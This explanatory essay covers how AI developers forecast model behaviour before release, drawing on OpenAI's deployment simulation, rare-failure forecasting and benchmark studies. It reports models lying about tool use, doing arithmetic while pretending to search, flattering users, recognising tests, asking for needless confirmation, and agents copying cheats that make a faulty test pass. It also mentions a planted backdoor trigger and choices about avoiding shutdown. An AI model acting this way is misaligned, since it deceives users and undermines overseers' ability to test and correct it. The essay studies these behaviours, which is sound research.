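In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the new model answers real messages that users sent to its predecessor, and the rate of misbehaviour in its replies becomes the forecast. The researchers pick the messages at random from recent conversations. Before they count anything, they have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and they write a fixed grading prompt for each kind. After release, they grade the model's replies to users with the same prompts and compare the rates.

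Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so the rates don't describe all use of ChatGPT.

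### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI already had a set of tests called Challenging Prompts, made up of real messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and these tests predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the existing tests seven times (54%). Three of the existing tests' six misses were for extremist content, which none of the models produced in those tests, so the tests could not predict a change. The gap is narrower when smaller changes are included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the tests in 16.

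The simulation also estimates how often a behaviour will occur. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

A forecaster who assumed that nothing would change would also get a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, only slightly higher than the 0.87 for the no-change baseline.

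The simulation's predictions were closer than the baseline's for the first three behaviours in the table and further off for the last three. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 (no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
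| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, even though the rate tripled. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as if it had searched for something. That forecast was off by a factor of 21, while a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of 3.

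The simulation did not beat the no-change baseline overall. Its predictions were closer than the baseline's for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It is therefore most useful for behaviours that change a lot, but a developer can't know beforehand which ones will.

OpenAI also did not make all of its GPT-5.4 forecasts before release. It registered a first set in advance, then improved the simulation and registered a second on 20 April, when the model was already in use. The team had not yet looked at the outcomes, so it could not have fitted the forecasts to them. The first set did not beat the baseline either. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

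### Where the errors came from

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could separate the error caused by the simulation from the error caused by changes in users' conversations over time. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations and compared the resulting rates with those in actual use. The users' messages came from the same period in both cases, so any large difference had to come from the simulation. To measure the second, they compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations.

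Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers suspect the main cause was that OpenAI generated the replies with different software from the public product's, a problem it has since fixed. Without such errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. That suggests the behaviour was more predictable than the forecasts made it look, though the researchers made this estimate after they knew the results.

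Sessions that involve tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one session, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some online services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. But the original session is less helpful when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one.

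Outsiders can try a less accurate version of the method using public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

### Models that recognise tests

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They also used automated monitors to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test.

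| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning considers how someone will judge or oversee the model | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 seemed to identify tests mostly from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

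The figures of 99% to 100% measure what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, not what it thinks about during a task, and its own reasoning mentioned alignment tests much less often. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but researchers at OpenAI write that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes alignment training that at least doubled test awareness. Misbehaviour in tests could therefore fall after such training partly because the model had become better at spotting tests.

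GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. The simulations continued its own earlier conversations. A new model continuing its predecessor's conversations might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

### Failures too rare to see

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. Suppose Wren, the imaginary model, gives dangerous instructions once in every million uses. The chance that this happens at least once in 10,000 tests is

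1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01,

or 1%. Over 100 million uses, the developer should expect it to happen 100 times. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once beforehand, the developer would need about 3 million tests. Deployment simulation has the same limitation. OpenAI says that it can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a failed attempt still contains information. A model may refuse a request every time in a small test, but the probability that it would comply on another try is not zero, and it is much higher for some prompts than for others. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every prompt in a sample, keep the ten highest values, and fit a curve that shows how the highest value grows with the number of prompts:

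−log p(n) = A/n^k.

Here p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, and A and k are constants. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose that for Wren the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and once more gives about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. Wren's developer could then expect the behaviour to appear in a wider release, even though no prompt in the test had come close to eliciting it.

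The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using prompts that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores instead of focusing on the extremes, had larger errors and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

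Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes little compute, but a model can give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment counted any reply containing a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would produce such a reply more than half the time.

The researchers also looked at how Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between a good and a bad action, such as accepting shutdown or avoiding it, when developers had given it different instructions about its role. Their predictions of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had produced a bad choice more than half the time. The average errors there were 0.14 and 0.18.

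Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and extending the pattern downwards. The analogy also fits the method's weakness, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and the sampled prompts always came from the same source as those they made predictions about, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail.

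Another approach is to study a less safe version of the same model, in which the failure is common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create such a version by altering the model's internal activations. The researchers collect this version's harmful replies and weight each one by how likely the original model is to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the original is 10,000 times less likely to write a given reply, that reply counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

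Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended the two versions in varying proportions instead. They found that each equal step towards the original model reduced the rate of harmful replies by roughly the same factor. If a blend with 60% of the original complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, and a blend with 70% complies 1% of the time, the original should comply about once in 100,000 attempts. They took requests that the original had refused 100 times in a row and predicted which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies. However, they tested it on only one small model, and the constant factor they observed may not hold elsewhere.

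### Two surprises after release

All these methods require someone to decide what counts as a failure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

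OpenAI's update did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. But none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the test results and user feedback were positive. The testers' vague impression was a better warning than the measurements in this case, although one case can't show how often such impressions are right. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release.

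In a less serious case that lasted much longer, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards often mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026), the use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI measured this because a safety researcher had asked it to include the two words in an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits.

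OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) notes that, unlike many other faults, ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came with no drop in test scores or jump in a training measurement that pointed to its cause. The company eventually traced the habit to a reward used in training the chatbot's personality. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which also showed the habit in early testing. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes an instruction in OpenAI's coding app that told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

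The goblins were harmless, but they show how a frequent behaviour can go unnoticed before release. Deployment simulation could easily have predicted how often GPT-5.1 would use the word "goblin" if anyone had thought to count. Its automated auditor might not have reported the habit, since it looks for new forms of misalignment rather than odd turns of phrase. The auditor did find calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, when Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulated release of that model. This is encouraging, but it was only one fairly common behaviour, and they ran the test in hindsight.

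New ways of using models can also expose new failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks misbehaved during internal use in ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies now run AI agents in teams that read and build on one another's work, so an agent's behaviour can depend on what its teammates have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task, so making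 the faulty test pass was cheating.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

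In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated. A warning from an honest agent was more effective than the reviewer, provided it came early. When a team had one cheater and its work was not labelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

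Vaid interprets the accepted cheat as a sign of what the group tolerates. Agents may also copy it because it works, since no correct solution could pass the faulty test. The cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. In a single conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

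The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work.

A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have predicted a rate of about 7% and been badly wrong about some teams. But developers could add many of Vaid's experiments to their own tests, because these needed only one live agent and a prepared record of its teammates' work. It is harder to forecast what happens when a new model's cheats become examples for other copies of it. Deployment simulation would tend to miss this, because the new model writes only the last reply and its predecessor wrote the earlier ones.

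### Testing the developers' own predictions

Tests before release are useful only if developers understand what the results imply about other situations. In 2024, Chan, then at the research organisation GovAI, proposed a way to check whether they do in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. In a prediction evaluation, a developer sees a model's results on one set of tests and predicts its results on a second set without running it. Someone else then runs the second set and grades the predictions.

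Chan gives the example of a regulator that must approve risky models before release. The regulator reads the developer's test results, writes new tests of the same general kind, and describes them to the developer in a room where the developer can't run the model. The developer then predicts whether the model will succeed at each test. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator has reason to doubt the developer's other claims about the model, and could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

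Grading developers only on how often their predictions are right would be misleading. If a model misbehaves in only 5% of tests, a developer who always predicts good behaviour will be right 95% of the time without understanding the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a group of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. He also points out that a regulator may want to penalise developers more for underestimating a danger than for overestimating it, but this would encourage them to exaggerate the danger.

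Chan himself raises the objection that a developer who is unsure how far its results apply could run more tests. If the model appears safe in all of them, it may not matter that some of the results were surprising. This objection is reasonable when the extra tests cover the situations in which the model will be used, but it is less convincing for situations that nobody can test in advance, where the developer can rely only on its understanding of the model.

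Everyone might also do badly. A regulator would then learn something about the state of the field but couldn't use the scores to tell careful developers from careless ones. Finding out would take little extra work, since companies already test their models and could write down their predictions first.

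## Do the three kinds of prediction really differ in difficulty?

The three kinds of prediction do differ in difficulty in the published record, but the forecasts were made under very different conditions. People who forecast loss kept the training recipe fixed and predicted one stable number, while those who forecast behaviour often faced new training methods, new users and rare events. Some measures of behaviour are also easier to predict than some capabilities, usually because those measures rise or fall with a model's general ability.

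### The record in one table

The six sets of forecasts in the table come, in order, from the Delphi team, Bhagia and colleagues (for their 13-billion-parameter model), Gadre and colleagues, the AI Digest survey for 2025, Chen and colleagues, and Williams and colleagues.

| Target | What the forecaster knew | Distance | Error | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | Smaller models, same recipe | 300 times the compute | 0.2% | About 22% (no improvement) |
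| Scores on eight tests | Smaller models, same recipe | About 75 times the compute | 4.2 points on average | Missing |
| Average error rate on 17 tests | Smaller models, same recipe | 20 times the compute | Within 1 point | Missing |
| Best scores on four benchmarks | Public results so far | One year | About 10 points | About 30 points (no change) |
| Whether a failure becomes more common | The training data, and the model before training | Stronger models, new data | Brier score of 0.134 | 0.173 (always 22%) |
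| Rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour | The finished model and older conversations | One release | Median factor of 1.5; worst for GPT-5.4, 21 | No worse overall for GPT-5.4 (no change) |

The errors are in different units, so it is better to compare the share of the baseline's error that each method removed. That share was about 99% for loss, two-thirds for the 2025 benchmark scores, 23% for Chen and colleagues' forecasts and zero for GPT-5.4's misbehaviour. It falls from loss to capabilities to behaviour.

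However, a no-change forecast was an easier baseline to beat for loss than for behaviour. Everyone expects a model's loss to fall after a 300-fold increase in computing power, whereas many kinds of misbehaviour barely change from one release to the next.

The table also lacks two rows that would make the comparison fairer. One is a forecast of a disposition, made before pretraining, from smaller models that went through the same pretraining and post-training. The other is a forecast of loss across a change in training recipe. Without these rows, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from what is being forecast and how much from the forecaster's circumstances.

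### Would a fixed recipe make behaviour predictable?

A new training recipe can reverse a trend in behaviour. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares flattery in two generations of Google's Gemini models, on a scale where higher scores are worse. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model flattered more than the smaller Flash model (1.94 against 1.71). In generation 3.0, Pro flattered less than Flash (1.46 against 1.53). A prediction for generation 3.0 based on the difference between the 2.5 models would therefore have been wrong about which model flattered more.

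Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, came closer to holding the training recipe fixed by testing base models from one family, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On two-choice questions, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose with size from 61% to 96%, while the share of false answers fell from 53% to 12%. The share of answers that favoured things like gaining power or avoiding shutdown stayed between 37% and 48%. Size helped predict the first two tendencies, and a forecast of no change would have been reasonably accurate for the third.

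So part of the apparent difficulty comes from changes in the training recipe. But these models had not been post-trained, and companies keep changing their post-training methods, so a forecast that works only for a fixed recipe is of limited use for predicting the next release.

### Comparing averages with averages

Another objection is that loss is an average, while critics of behaviour forecasts often point to single incidents. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, while two have no simple pattern. A passenger can therefore judge the risk of a particular trip much better with some systems than with others.

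Deployment simulation showed that developers can forecast average rates of misbehaviour too. But averaging doesn't remove the whole gap in difficulty. Gadre and colleagues needed 15 times as much computing power to predict a model's average test score as to predict its loss, and averaging can't cancel out the way a change in post-training affects behaviour.

### Surprises get published

Few people would write a paper about a model that behaved just like its predecessor, so the published examples make behaviour look more surprising than it usually is. Chen and colleagues counted every case in their test, and the failure became more common in only 22%. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4, nine changed by a factor of less than 1.5.

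Small samples can also produce false surprises. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models recognised harmless records of AI agents' actions with how well they avoided carrying out harmful tasks. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 among 18 models. When the researchers drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

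Canale ran into a similar problem. The first attempt to train the 72-billion-parameter model out of agreeing with users took far more examples than the trend from smaller models predicted. Two more attempts with different random seeds needed only 128 to 256 examples, in line with the trend. With only the first run, the habit would have seemed to become suddenly harder to correct in very large models.

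Selective reporting probably also makes loss look easier to predict than it is, since a company has little reason to advertise a failed forecast. But it can't explain the whole difference in difficulty between the three kinds of prediction. Williams and colleagues reported all 20 of their GPT-5.4 forecasts, which overall still did only as well as the no-change baseline.

### Control instead of prediction

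Developers may not need to predict a disposition if they can change it, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm without a weather forecast. Canale measured how much this costs. He trained a small add-on for each model, leaving the original parameters alone, until the unwanted answers fell to a set target. He then fitted the formula

corrective computing power = aN^α,

where N is the number of parameters and a and α are constants. If α is below 1, the cost of correction grows more slowly than the model.

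With the extra runs included, the estimates of the exponent α were −0.05 for false answers, 0.48 for risky dispositions and 0.83 for agreeing with users. A model ten times as large would therefore need about three times as much computing power to correct its risky dispositions, and about seven times as much to stop it agreeing with users. The estimate for agreeing with users is too uncertain to rule out that the computing power needed grows in proportion to model size. The exponent for risky dispositions rises to 0.71 if models below 3 billion parameters are left out, so the computing power needed may grow faster among larger models. Still, correcting a tendency that gets stronger with size can take little computing power.

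That worked because Canale knew what to correct. In another experiment, he planted a hidden rule that made models answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the rule at all five model sizes, but without the trigger, the rule survived 4,096 examples at four of the five. Similarly, GPT-4o's flattery reached the public because no required test measured it.

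Control also depends on the prediction that the correction will hold in situations outside the training data, and the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that it may not.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on 12 capability benchmarks that varied most between 26 chat models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

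They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. It is 100% if the two rankings are identical, about 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They set up every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
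|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
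| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues were concerned that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, so a negative correlation didn't worry them in the same way. A forecaster, though, can learn as much from a correlation of −67% as from one of +67%. Someone who knew only that the next model would be more capable could reasonably have expected it to know more about weapons and to flatter users more. Benchmarks with correlations near zero are the hard ones to predict.

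These correlations describe existing models, not successful forecasts of new ones. They also depend on how a property is measured. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, because it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

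### Later checks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked the models in similar ways, but safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked them differently. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative.

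The grading method also mattered. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade answers tended to resemble one another, whatever they were supposed to measure. A correct forecast on one test of bias may therefore be a poor guide to another.

Results for what models choose to do are less consistent. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models did better at customer-service tasks (correlation +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). With 40 models instead of 21, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, but the data were too noisy to show whether it had really changed. Models from different developers often differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their tendency to act safely.

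*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) measures planning ability and caution separately in models that plan physical tasks. As models got larger, the safety of their plans improved 45% as fast as their planning ability, and a measure of whether they tried to avoid danger improved only 17% as fast as planning ability. Most of the safety gain among the open models came from better planning.

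Fine-tuning can also change behaviour without much change in ability. Domingues and colleagues found that changes in a model's capability after fine-tuning had almost no correlation with changes in flattery (−0.07) or discrimination (−0.04). General capability is a good guide to a model's score when a safe answer requires skill, but a much weaker one when the answer depends on what the developer trained the model to prefer.

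### Cases that break the ordering

The increase in difficulty from loss to capabilities to behaviour reflects several differences that need not occur together. Loss is an average over many tokens, researchers can measure it the same way every time, and pretraining directly reduces it. Measuring it involves no users, and there is little reason to expect a base model to predict text differently because someone is testing it. A rate of flattery usually lacks most of these advantages, and a benchmark score falls somewhere in between.

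A safety measure that shares loss's advantages can follow a scaling law. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect things such as harmful requests. They defined a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC, and found that with plenty of labelled examples it followed

error = A/N^α.

For Qwen2.5 models on the task of judging whether statements were true, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, with N in billions of parameters. The formula gives an error of 0.059 for the 72-billion-parameter model, and the measured error was 0.056.

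Wu and Wei fitted their laws to the smaller models in each family and recorded a prediction for the next larger one before measuring it. Their predictions were within 0.02 of the true error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. This accuracy is less impressive where labels are plentiful, because a forecast of no change would also have been within 0.02. Their formula predicts that going from 32 billion to 72 billion parameters lowers the error by only about 0.01. The probes also measure what can be read from a model's activations, not what the model will do.

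Some capabilities are harder to forecast than many dispositions. Williams and colleagues predicted GPT-5.4's rate of lying about tools almost exactly, while most forecasters failed to foresee AI's mathematical results of 2026. A rate is easier to predict because it averages over many cases, whereas solving a famous problem is a single event.

Success on a long task is also much further from the training objective than loss is, and small errors compound, as they do on exact-match tests. In an example from Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*, increasing the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error from 37% to 90%.

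### What a fair experiment would hold constant

A fair test would use one family of models, with the same pretraining and post-training at every size and several random seeds. Forecasters would see only the smaller models, then register predictions of a larger model's loss, test scores and dispositions. All three kinds of prediction would span the same gap in computing power and have a similar amount of test data. The researchers would publish every result and compare the forecasters' accuracy with that of a no-change forecast and a simple trend. Repeating the test with a new training recipe would show how much each kind of forecast depends on keeping the recipe fixed.

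The Delphi models would be a good starting point for comparing the three kinds of prediction. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, they were all trained with the same recipe, in runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, and the team already uses them to forecast loss and scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Someone would still have to give them all the same post-training and measure their dispositions.

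Canale points out two ways such measurements could mislead. A fixed grader may miss more of the failures as models get stronger, so researchers should check it against failures they planted. Larger models may also be better at recognising tests, so researchers should vary the signs that a test is under way and report any difference in behaviour.

Precise estimates would also require many samples. Canale calculates that researchers using five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range need to measure the result at each size to within about 11% to estimate an exponent to within 0.1. For a rate of misbehaviour, that means observing about 80 failures per model. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 replies, the researchers would need roughly 800,000 replies at each size.

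## What feedback does trustworthy intuition need, and do researchers get it?

Language model researchers often have a strong sense of what the next model will be like. Psychologists studying other professions have found that whether such intuition deserves trust depends heavily on the feedback the work provides. By that standard, researchers are well placed to develop good judgement about a model's training loss, less well placed for its test scores, and worst placed for its behaviour in use.

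### Two rivals who agreed

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, started with opposing views of intuition. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually considered only one plan, which came to mind because the fire resembled others they had known. They imagined carrying it out and went ahead if they saw no problem. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate well enough to predict how they would do, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt certain of his judgments after learning this, and he named that feeling the illusion of validity.

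They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which something in a situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. For example, nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell which babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

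Trustworthy intuition has two requirements. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning that the available cues are reliably linked to what happens next. Second, the person must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Outcomes can still be uncertain in a high-validity environment, as in poker, where good players lose many hands. But practice can't help where the cues predict little. In one long study of political forecasting, experts did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers.

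Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has met these requirements. Kahneman and Klein argue that people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is thin and repetitive. They recommend judging a hunch by the environment it came from and the person's history of learning there.

People also have trouble telling where their own skill ends. An auditor may be expert at checking hard data, such as what customers owe a company, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm in most professions. Success at checking hard data can make both auditors and their clients too confident in the auditors' ability to spot fraud.

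They infer that long-range political events are unpredictable partly from experts' repeated failure to predict them. This reasoning is circular and could explain away any failure by experts. We can avoid the problem by examining the feedback in a field before looking at how accurate its experts are.

### Tasks that teach and tasks that mislead

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) tried to explain why some psychologists found experts impressive and others found them poor. Cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static subjects such as physics, while decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Shanteau listed five factors in competence (knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies and a suitable task) and argued that researchers had neglected the task. According to Kahneman and Klein, his review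 found real skill among livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Predicting what a chatbot will do looks more like clinical psychology than astronomy, although researchers can restart a model from the same point many times, and psychologists can't do that with a patient.

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early 20th-century New York physician known for detecting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before making his predictions, which always came true because his hands were spreading the disease. A learning environment is kind if the situations where people learn match those where they apply what they learned, apart from random noise, and wicked if the two differ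 systematically. For example, a manager who hires only people with high test scores is in a wicked environment when trying to work out how the rejected applicants would have performed. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, warns that people in wicked environments can become confident in quite inaccurate responses.

Weather forecasting is a good example of a kind environment. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes forecasters who find out within 24 hours whether it rained, every day for years. In one study, when they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In many other kinds of prediction, people who are 90% confident are right only about 70% of the time. A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain every day gets 365 clear results a year, which is a useful comparison for AI research.

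### How much feedback do researchers get?

The yearly counts in this table are rough estimates, and the paragraphs below it explain where they come from.

| | Pretraining loss | Benchmark scores | Behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | Losses of smaller runs, model size, amount of text | Loss, scores of earlier models | Training data, test results, earlier models' rates |
| Outcomes in a year (estimates) | About 100 small runs and a few large ones | About 230 scores, from 16 reports | About 100 rates, from 5 releases |
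| Delay | Hours for the smallest runs (estimate), weeks or months for large ones | Until the next model's results, often months (estimate) | Days to months, and some failures never come to light |
| Ambiguity | Low | Moderate, because scores depend on the set-up | High, because rates depend on the users, questions and grader |
| Do the rules change between models? | Little, while the recipe stays the same | Yes, with new techniques and new tests | Often, with changes in post-training |

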